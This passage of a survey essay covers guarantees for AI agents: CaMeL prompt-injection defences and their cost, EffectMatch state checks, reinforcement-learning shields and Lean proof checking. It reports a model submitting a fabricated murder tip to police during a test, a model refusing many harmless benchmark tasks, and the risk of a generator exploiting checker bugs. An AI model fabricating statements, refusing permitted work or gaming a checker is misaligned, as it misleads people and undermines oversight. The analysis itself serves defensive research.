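*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) examines what happens when one CaMeL agent delegates tasks to others. Each agent had the guarantee individually, but the group did not, because the distinction between instructions and untrusted data could disappear when one agent passed a task to another. The paper restores the guarantee for the group by sending instructions and data through separate channels and making the interpreter keep them apart. The proof assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, but the current one can miss cases in which untrusted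 data affects a value only by determining which branch runs.

To measure the cost, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the AgentDojo tools among groups of agents. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks completed.

| Model | No fixed plans | Each agent protected | Whole group protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
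| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack, so its row covers only the 45 tasks without refusals. On all 97 tasks, its score fell from 69.1 to 52.6 percent with the whole group protected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points each, far more than the two strongest models. Results were similar but less regular on a second benchmark, which covers industrial equipment maintenance. GPT-5.5 lost 8.0 points, Fable 5 lost 20.5, and the three weaker models lost between 25 and 37.5.

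Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. When a tool's result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can take that step, but a plan-first agent can take it only if the planning model anticipated it. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the plan continued with the wrong data. The planning model also has to write code to process results it hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add exact descriptions of every tool's output.

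A stronger model can anticipate more of the possible results and write a branch for each, which would explain why it loses less. In the extreme case, a planner could write a loop that offers every tool and lets the data determine which one is called next. This plan could handle any result and would technically satisfy control-flow integrity, but a hostile document could then control every action. If Alice asks the assistant to follow whatever instructions an attached document contains, she wants the document to determine the actions, and no plan can both allow this and protect her from the document.

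The benefit of the guarantee also depends on the model. Without fixed plans, attacks succeeded in 36.1 percent of runs with GPT-4.1 and in none of the 949 runs with GPT-5.5. Fixed plans therefore lowered GPT-5.5's capability on this benchmark by 20.6 points with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and that larger trials with adaptive attackers have broken every leading model tested. The GPT-5.5 result is statistical evidence about these particular attacks, whereas control-flow integrity would also hold against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

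### A valid form with a false statement

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described the case and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

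Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's report. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, give personal data, buy anything or make destructive submissions, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

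The submission would have passed a schema check and a type check, since the form required text and the model supplied it. Enforcing Anthropic's instructions as access rules would probably not have helped either, unless somebody had classified a false tip as destructive. Information-flow labels record where a text came from, but not whether it is true. The same words would have been a useful tip if a real witness had submitted them, but no check on the call can examine what somebody saw on a street in Philadelphia.

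A rule against submitting any form would have prevented the incident. It would also have stopped the agent from booking a table, registering for a course or, on many websites, searching. A narrower rule against sending witness statements to the police would have taken away almost none of the agent's capability, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand.

### Checking the resulting state

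Some unwanted results come from the tool rather than the call. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a company approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent makes exactly this call and the database reports success. But the database also contains a *trigger*, a routine that runs automatically after certain changes, and the trigger adds a notification that nobody approved.

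Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, compares the resulting changes with the approved ones before making them permanent:

1. Before the call runs, the company's software states the approved set of changes, A. Here A contains only the new status of invoice 4711.
2. EffectMatch checks that it can observe or block every route by which the call could make a lasting change.
3. The database carries out the call inside a *transaction*, a group of changes that it can still undo.
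4. EffectMatch collects all the changes in the transaction, including those made by triggers. Call this set E.
5. If E is complete and equal to A, the changes become permanent. Otherwise the database undoes them all.

In the example, E contains the notification and the new status, so the database undoes both. EffectMatch also records the decision so that later steps don't treat the payment as done.

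This extends a hard guarantee beyond the call to some of its consequences, because the transaction lets EffectMatch intervene before a violation inside the database becomes final.

In tests on three database tasks, Zhang and colleagues used hidden triggers to add, remove or alter data. A rule that examined only the calls accepted all 27 faulty results because the calls were unchanged. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and accepted all nine correct results. On 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, it rejected all 117 incorrect results and accepted all 36 results from runs without faults.

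Checking the state can also block fewer correct results than checking the calls. On a larger set of 206 tasks, some agents made an error and then recovered. A simpler safeguard that discarded any run with a tool error therefore lost 21 of 618 correct results, while EffectMatch kept all 618. The check typically added about a millisecond per task.

These tests showed no loss of capability, but they gave EffectMatch the right answer, A. For the 206 tasks, A was the saved result of an earlier run without faults. For the 12 tasks, Zhang and colleagues worked out A by hand from the request, the initial data and the business rules. They say A must not come from the agent, because the agent would then be approving its own work. Someone else must therefore know in advance exactly which changes the task should produce. That is realistic for paying an invoice or cancelling an order, where a few fields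 change according to fixed rules.

The guarantee also assumes that EffectMatch observes every relevant change, that the approval software and observation tools are trustworthy, and that nobody alters the database's configuration during the run. Above all, it requires a way to hold the changes back. If the call goes to an outside service that doesn't offer one, EffectMatch can't recall a message that has already arrived. It can only inspect the available evidence afterwards and stop the agent from continuing.

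The police form was an outside service of this kind. Even with complete observation, the result would have been one new tip in the police's records, which is what someone who approved the submission would have expected. Nobody could have specified an approved outcome in advance, because Anthropic had let the model decide what the task was.

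## Shields for reinforcement learning agents

EffectMatch can inspect a change before making it permanent because a database can undo it. But a car can't undo driving off a cliff, and braking at the edge is too late, so a guarantee for such a system has to rest on predicting where each action could lead. A *shield* is a monitor that makes this prediction with a model of the environment and blocks any action after which a violation might become unavoidable.

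Most research on shields concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward. The agent finds out what actions do by trying them, so without protection it will usually take many unsafe actions before it learns to avoid them.

### Building a shield

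Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield before training starts, in five steps:

1. Write the specification as an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that changes state with each event. Some of its states count as safe, and a run obeys the specification if the automaton never leaves them. This is possible for any safety property in linear temporal logic, a standard language for rules about sequences of events.
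2. Write a coarse model of the environment as another automaton. It must allow everything the real environment can do. It may allow more, and it can leave out whatever has no bearing on the specification.
3. Combine the two automata into a game, in which each position is a pair of states, one from each automaton. In every round, the agent picks an action and the environment picks any response that the model allows. The agent loses if the specification automaton ever enters an unsafe state.
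4. Compute the *winning region*, the set of positions from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.
5. At each position in the winning region, remove every action that could lead out of it.

The fourth step works backwards from the violations. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, describe the standard procedure. Let W₀ be the set of all safe positions, and repeatedly compute

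Wₖ₊₁ = { g in Wₖ : for some action, every possible next position is in Wₖ }

until nothing changes. This always finishes because there are finitely many positions to discard. Every position that remains has at least one action that is certain to stay in the region. An agent that starts inside therefore never runs out of permitted actions and never breaks the specification, whichever learning algorithm it uses.

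### The water tank

In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a hot-water tank and must learn to keep the heater's energy use low. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litres a second flow out at all times. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

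The model counts in whole litres, so the permitted levels run from 1 to 99. If the agent opens the valve, the worst case is three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow:

level after three seconds = level now + 3 × (2 − 0) = level now + 6.

If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, the level can reach 99 before the agent can close the valve again. If it opens the valve at 94 litres, the level can reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

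The general algorithm finds the same limit. In its first round, it discards positions in which the valve has been open for two seconds and the tank holds 98 litres or more, because the valve must stay open for another second and the level may reach 100. By the end of the second round, it has also discarded positions in which the valve has been open for one second and the tank holds 96 litres or more. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to one of these positions, so the shield removes that action. The position at 94 litres with the valve closed stays in the winning region because the agent can keep the valve closed.

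A monitor that looked only one second ahead would allow the agent to open the valve at 97 litres, because the level would still be at most 99 a second later. But the agent would then have to either risk an overflow or break the rule about the valve.

Similar reasoning gives the lower limit. The agent may close the valve only when the level is at least 4 litres, because three seconds of maximum outflow will then leave at least 1 litre. Once the valve is open again, the level can't fall further, because inflow is at least as high as outflow.

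The game has 602 positions, which come from combining roughly 100 water levels with six valve conditions (open or closed, for one, two, or at least three seconds). Alshiekh and colleagues' software produced the shield in less than a second.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield can also protect a trained agent without changing it. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

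A designer who uses a post-posed shield during training must decide how to score an action that the shield replaced. The designer can penalize the action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Without a penalty, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions. Even a penalty doesn't guarantee that it stops, so the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

A shielded environment is mathematically another environment, so a learning algorithm that provably finds the best policy in ordinary environments also finds the best policy that a shield permits. For this result, Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the agent also observes the shield's state and that the rule for replacing actions doesn't change over time. The best permitted policy may be worse than the best policy overall.

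### Why the shield blocks no more than its model requires

The shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a position outside the winning region, where the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps whatever the agent does. Suppose the environment chooses at random among all the responses the model allows, giving each a positive probability. The blocked action then carries some risk of a violation, however well the agent acts afterwards. Such an environment fits the model and everything the shield has observed, so the real environment might be like it. Any shield that guarantees safety in every environment covered by the model must therefore block the action.

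Even with this proof, the shield can block more than safety requires in the real environment. If the water supply never delivers more than 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, because the level reaches at most 98.5, but the shield still forbids it. This is over-blocking, which is distinct from the loss caused by the rule itself, as described in the section on monitors. Here it comes entirely from the coarseness of the model, so a better model would reduce it.

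### Behaviour outside the model

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a fault in the water supply sends 3 litres a second into the tank just after the agent has opened the valve at 93 litres. After three seconds, the tank would need to hold 102 litres, so it overflows even though the shield worked as designed.

As soon as the environment does something that the model rules out, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. The construction does this because the agent only has to be safe in environments that fit the model. If behavior the model rules out counted against the agent, the environment could win from any position by flooding the tank.

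As a result, the guarantee lapses where the model is wrong. The shield also stops restricting the agent there, because every action in the paradise state counts as winning. An engineer could treat entry into this state as an alarm and hand control to an emergency procedure, but that procedure would need its own justification because the proof no longer applies.

### Performance in the original experiments

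Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the water tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all of them and often learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. On the water tank, both kinds of agent found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

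In the larger grid world, a robot had to visit two regions while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. Only the version that ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty when the shield corrected an action found the best path. Other shielded versions settled on worse paths, so how a designer connects a shield to the learning process can affect capability even when the shield is the same.

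Part of the shields' advantage came from the scoring, because crashes carried penalties in the grid worlds and the car simulation, and a shield that prevented crashes also prevented the penalties. Seaquest is a fairer test of capability because the agent's only goal was the game score. The agent steers a submarine, and the shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing needlessly without rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations of these rules and didn't change the agent's performance.

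### Looking a few moves ahead in Atari games

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) tried to shield agents in many more games. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault. They then tested well-known agents of the time without a shield. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, including the one about the gun, and only four properties held for all the agents.

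The shield uses the emulator, the program that runs the games, as its model, because there was no other model from which to compute a winning region. Before each move, it simulates possible sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps. Among the actions that begin at least one safe sequence, it picks the one the agent ranks highest. With n actions and a horizon of H steps, there can be n^H sequences. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so there can be about 1.9 million sequences for five steps and 3.6 trillion for ten. The shield usually needs to examine far fewer, because it tries the agent's own plan first and searches for alternatives only if that plan leads to a violation.

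Without any retraining, a five-step shield eliminated all violations of the properties that Giacobbe and colleagues had classed as needing little foresight. Average rewards were only marginally higher. For DQN, one type of agent, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run with or without the shield. In Bowling, for example, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins, too early for a five-step shield to detect the problem.

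The emulator is an exact model, so the failures came from the short horizon. Unlike a winning region, which covers the whole future, this shield guarantees only that the agent takes a safe path through the next five steps if there is one. That path may end in a position from which every continuation is unsafe. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) looks further ahead with a learned model of the game and learned estimates of later safety violations, but its bounds are only probabilistic.

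### Budgets for risk

In many environments every useful action carries some risk, so a shield that allows no risk would block all of them. A *probabilistic shield* instead blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a slippery grid world with lava, using thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent. With either threshold, the agent reached a high reward early in training and had few violations. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava.

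A threshold for each action doesn't necessarily limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose an action has a 1 percent chance of ending in lava and otherwise returns the agent to a spot where it can stay safely. The action passes a 1 percent threshold every time, but an agent that takes it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of ending up in lava.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) addresses this with a budget for the whole run. The designer assigns penalties to unwanted events, and the budget limits their expected total. The agent carries its remaining budget from state to state. A learned *critic*, a network that predicts future penalties, estimates the lowest total that could follow each action. If the agent's proposed mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield adds the safest action to the mixture with just enough probability to bring the expected total back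 within budget.

ProSh can find policies that a classic shield excludes. In a small example with a cost limit of 0.5, the best permitted policy chooses between a risky and a safe action with equal probability, which gives an expected reward and an expected cost of 0.5 each. ProSh therefore allows the risky action half the time, while a classic shield never allows it. A run that takes the risky action can cost more than 0.5, because ProSh applies the limit only to the average cost.

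For a starting budget that the critic considers achievable, ProSh guarantees that

expected cost ≤ budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later costs less weight. If γ is 0.99 and Δ is 0.01, the expected cost may exceed the budget by 2. The bound is a theorem, but Δ is the largest error over all states and actions, and nobody can easily determine this for a trained network.

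In deterministic environments, as the critic's error shrinks to zero, the shielded policies include one that earns as much reward as the best policy within the cost limit. The proof doesn't extend to environments that involve chance.

In tests on six simulated robot tasks, ProSh mostly stayed within its safety limits. On the Half Cheetah running task, it earned more reward than three of the five competing algorithms, and neither of the other two earned more without breaking the limit. On Hopper, another running task, the competing algorithm PPO-Saute earned the most reward while staying within the limit. On a navigation task called Point Goal, ProSh earned less than two algorithms that broke the limit, while PPO-Saute stayed within it but earned almost nothing. All the competitors were also designed to limit unsafe behavior, so these results don't measure how much reward an unconstrained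 agent would have earned.

### Learning the model from samples

A classic shield's guarantees depend on a model that somebody has to supply. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate the relevant part of the model from data. They sample every action many times in every state of a simulator and calculate an interval for the probability of each outcome. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals. The resulting guarantee is statistical. If all the intervals are correct, which holds with 95 percent confidence, any policy the shield permits satisfies the specification with at least a chosen probability. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that the shield permits every policy that is safe for all probabilities within the intervals.

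The number of samples determines how much the shield blocks. Suppose 5,000 intervals share the permitted 5 percent error, so that each may be wrong with probability τ = 0.00001. If an action has not led to a bomb in N samples, the upper end of its interval is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

After 10 samples, the shield has to assume that a harmless action has about a 70 percent chance of being fatal. That figure falls to 1.2 percent after 1,000 samples and 0.06 percent after 20,000.

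The experiments showed this effect in six small environments, including a version of Pac-Man. With few samples, the agents were safer than required but earned less reward, and in some cases no shield could meet the required probability. As the samples increased towards 20,000 per action and state, the reward approached that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents with a simpler shield, which treated the estimated probabilities as exact, often earned high rewards with few samples but frequently failed the safety requirement. The requirements were sometimes loose, and in one grid world the agent only had to avoid bombs in at least half of all runs.

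Other shields learn their model while the agent is training. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build an automaton from the agent's experience and treat situations with similar consequences as the same. Their shield can then block an untried action if it resembles one that went badly. It allows everything it has no evidence against, because the agent couldn't explore otherwise. It therefore can't prevent all violations early in training, and its safety proof applies only once the learned model covers everything the real environment does.

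The shield reduced the number of training episodes with violations in all seven environments, by 77 percent in a car-racing game but only about 20 percent in a grid world with a second robot. The table shows how the best policies from training performed afterwards, averaged over 30 training runs.

| Environment | Reward, no shield | Reward, learned shield | Safe episodes, no shield | Safe episodes, learned shield |
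|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 918.9 | 921.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Grid world | 0.37 | 0.07 | 80% | 73% |
| Cliff walk | −69.1 | −65.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Taxi | −147.6 | −92.9 | 57% | 100% |
| Self-driving car | 28.8 | 29.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Sidewalk | 0.93 | 0.67 | 93% | 89% |
| Car racing | 375.5 | 622.1 | 100% | 100% |

The shield improved the reward in five environments but reduced both reward and safety in the other two. Waga and colleagues suggest that it had generalised too far from bad experiences and blocked actions the agent needed to explore. This loss of capability came from errors in the learned model, since the specification didn't require the shield to block those actions.

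Even an accurate model can become outdated when friction changes or a robot picks up a heavy load. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, estimate such changes from the robot's latest movements. Their shield predicts the result of each candidate action and adds a safety margin based on its recent prediction errors. This limits the average rate of violations to a bound that depends on the prediction error, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular run is safe.

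### When no safe action exists

The wrapper described earlier can always fall back on a safe default, but the water tank has no single action that is always safe. The tank eventually runs dry if the valve stays closed and overflows if it stays open. The shield therefore relies on the winning region, where every position has some safe action, though not always the same one. If the tank starts at 99 litres with a valve that has just opened, it is already outside the region and no shield can guarantee safety.

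Shields without a winning region need another fallback. If every path within the horizon is unsafe, Giacobbe and colleagues' shield allows the agent's chosen action, while ProSh chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost. Both are reasonable, but neither prevents the violation.

An agent can also run out of safe actions because the specification changes. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. They prepare a shield for each possible obstacle in advance and combine the relevant shields when the robot detects the obstacles. Allowing only the actions that all these shields permit can leave the robot with none, for example when one obstacle requires it to turn left and another requires it to turn right. The software therefore has to rule out such positions, then any position from which the robot could be forced into them, and so on.

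This doesn't help if the robot is already in one of those positions when it detects the second obstacle. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything beyond the robot's sensor range as unsafe, so the robot always has a way to stay within the area it can observe. It switches to a new shield only when its current position is in that shield's winning region. The robot therefore always has a safe action, but it can't take a route that would force it to enter an area it hasn't yet observed.

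### Size and the environments that remain out of reach

The number of positions in the game is at most the number of states in the specification automaton multiplied by the number in the environment model. The model is usually the problem, because its size grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot described by 12 position and speed variables, each divided into 100 steps, has 10^24 states. An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, which can be in about 10^308 states.

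A shield only needs to model the variables that affect safety, so its model can be much smaller than the agent's full environment. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield for Seaquest used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. In the Pac-Man experiment on robust shielding, the coins alone could be arranged in up to 2^28 ways, but they don't affect whether the ghost catches the player. Leaving them out reduced the model from as many as a trillion states to 4,624. The agent still observed the coins and could learn strategies of any complexity for collecting them, so a small safety model doesn't limit the agent to simple tasks.

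Physical systems raise a further difficulty because positions and speeds vary continuously. Corsi and colleagues divide them into a grid and account for every cell the system might reach. The resulting shield is sound but may block safe actions, and the method may fail to find a shield even if one exists. A finer grid reduces these problems but takes more computation. Their combined shields took a few minutes to prepare and up to a few seconds to update at each step, which would be too slow for a car in traffic.

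For an agent that deals with people, the main obstacle is modeling their reactions. To enforce the harm rule for the office assistant, a shield would need a model that covers every way a recipient might react to an email. A model broad enough to guarantee this would include a harmful reaction to almost any message, so the shield would block nearly all of them. A narrower model would let the assistant work, but the guarantee would not cover reactions the model left out.

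## Machine-checked proofs and verified programs

A proof checker, unlike a shield, needs no model of the world, because a proof's correctness depends only on its text. This makes mathematics the strongest case for combining a hard guarantee with great capability.

These systems use the wrapper design described earlier. A person fixes a statement, an AI model proposes proofs of it, and a checker accepts or rejects each one. If no proof passes, the safe default is to release nothing. The model can make mistakes, a freedom Turing wanted for machines, because only accepted proofs are released.

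### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

In Lean, a statement is a type, just as text and whole numbers are, and the values of that type, called *terms*, are its proofs. Proving a statement means constructing a term of the right type. Here is a complete theorem in two lines:

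```
theorem and_swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the claim that, for any statements P and Q, "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The second line is the proof, a function that takes a proof h of "P and Q" and returns a proof of "Q and P". Since h is a pair, h.1 is a proof of P and h.2 is a proof of Q.

Lean's *kernel*, a small program that makes the final check on every proof, works out the type of each part. Here h.2 has type Q and h.1 has type P, so the new pair has type Q ∧ P, as the first line requires. If the second line were ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the pair would have type P ∧ Q and the kernel would reject it. Once the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds for all statements P and Q, which no amount of testing on examples could establish.

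People rarely write longer proofs as terms. They write commands that search for a term, such as "grind", which appears in Lean's home page example, a short proof that factorials are always positive. A bug in a search command can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the finished term regardless of where it came from. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) calls the part of Lean that turns people's text into terms "untrusted by design".

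A language model is one more untrusted source of terms, and nothing in the argument limits how capable it may be. Intelligence helps in finding a proof but isn't needed to check one. If a proof takes 30 steps and each step has ten plausible options, there are 10^30 possible sequences to search, but the checker only has to examine the 30 steps it is given.

### The proofs of 2026

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about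 20 work-years. By November, a team of 1,000 agents using an early version of a newer model had reproduced the Fermat proof (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026), in 30 hours (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a five-year project to formalize the theorem, compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed that it checks out. In his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that the work adds essentially nothing new to mathematical knowledge, because it follows the early literature and hardly anyone doubted the theorem.

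The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetry, was less certain. Its original proof covers about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. To formalize the classification in Lean, staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, as well as many misprints and dropped hypotheses. One published argument, for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, had a flaw, so the project took another route, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Checking improved the proof here, because the agents had to repair steps that human readers had accepted.

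Both of those theorems had human proofs. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had none. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things they established:

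1. The formal statement is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people reported.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independent checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations the results depend on and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, together with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same statements. Six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run.

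The proof was machine-checked before people fully understood it. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a 265-page working draft, still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright, and it takes some of its inputs from the Lean code. This case is evidence against the view that a system must be predictable before anyone can verify its work.

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem implies that a system that is both accurate and trusted cannot be a human-level reasoner, as they define these terms. A model whose results count only after a sound check is accurate in their sense, and mathematicians trust it. It would therefore not meet their definition of a human-level reasoner even if it proved the Riemann hypothesis.

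### The gap between a formal statement and its meaning

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a human reader has to judge whether that statement is the one people had in mind.

A function can satisfy a proven theorem and still be wrong. The factorial example on Lean's home page defines the factorial of 0 as 1 and the factorial of n + 1 as (n + 1) times the factorial of n. If somebody mistyped the multiplier as (n + 2), the function would no longer be the factorial, but every value would still be positive, so the kernel would still accept a valid proof that "factorials are positive."

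Buzzard gives a more famous example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A natural-looking Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. This kind of mistake is fairly harmless, because no proof of a false statement will pass. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the full conjecture, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it does.

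How much a person must read to rule this out varies widely. For the Riemann hypothesis, it is a short statement and the Mathlib definitions behind it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that statement, which people had written well before the proof existed. For the finite simple groups, it is around 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and when Buzzard wrote, nobody claimed to have checked carefully that they describe the right groups. Buzzard considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they do. This is reasonable for errors that drop a real group from the list, because they would make the theorem false, but not for errors that make the list too long, because they would leave the theorem true and easier to prove.

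Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, consider AI systems that translate written mathematics into Lean. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in such texts is, in general, harder than the halting problem. They also show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to its written proof. This mismatch is a good reason not to cite a Lean file as evidence for the argument in a paper, but it doesn't cast doubt on the formal theorem, which has its own proof in Lean. The hardness result also doesn't prevent an expert from reading a particular statement and judging it correctly.

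### Faults in the checker

The guarantee also assumes that the axioms are consistent and that the kernel is sound. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Results that Hales describes translate a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory, with extra assumptions about very large infinite sets, so most mathematicians should find the axioms easy to accept. (By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no such system can prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.)

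The kernel was the weaker point in 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, that both the official kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted. The conjecture says that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. De Moura's postmortem traces the error to two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one kind of expression, and a week-old version of nanoda checked such expressions but failed to verify a type name. The false proof used an expression that both programs accepted because of these bugs. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after they received a report of the bug.

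Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), arguing that Lean's kernel contains too much. He added that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura offered some contrary evidence, reporting that an OpenAI cybersecurity system had found more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda caught all of them.

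A sound kernel does not help someone who relies on the wrong display. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a few lines of nonsense next to the check marks that normally indicate a correct proof. A bug in how Lean splits text strings, outside the logic of the kernel, caused this.

These cases qualify the claim that the generator may be arbitrarily capable, which holds only if the checker is sound. If the checker has a bug, a more capable generator is more likely to find it, and an AI under pressure to deliver a proof might exploit it instead of doing the work. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an agent try this without explicit instructions. But the checker has to withstand whatever the generator can produce, so a more capable generator requires a more robust checker.

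### Results withheld for want of a proof

A sound checker withholds every true result that has no formal proof yet. OpenAI's October release gives a rough idea of how much that could exclude. Had OpenAI published only papers whose Lean code proves the main theorem, at most about 250 of the 722 would have appeared. Of the 470 or so others, three have since proved bad enough to retract, all because of a sign error. More errors may turn up, but if most of those papers are right, the rule would have held back hundreds of correct papers to avoid a few mistakes.

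Some of this loss is only delay. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. A publisher can avoid the rest by requiring a formal proof only for results *labelled as checked*, so that unchecked papers can still appear without the label. Any policy that publishes good papers can follow this rule, so the rule does not lower the best achievable performance, just as wrapping a poem in JSON does not. The loss returns where acting on an unproved claim is unacceptable. For example, a wrong dose can harm a patient even if it was never labelled as checked.

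### Programs that come with proofs

The same split works for software. A person writes a specification, a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and the kernel checks the proof. The program may come from any source and use any technique.

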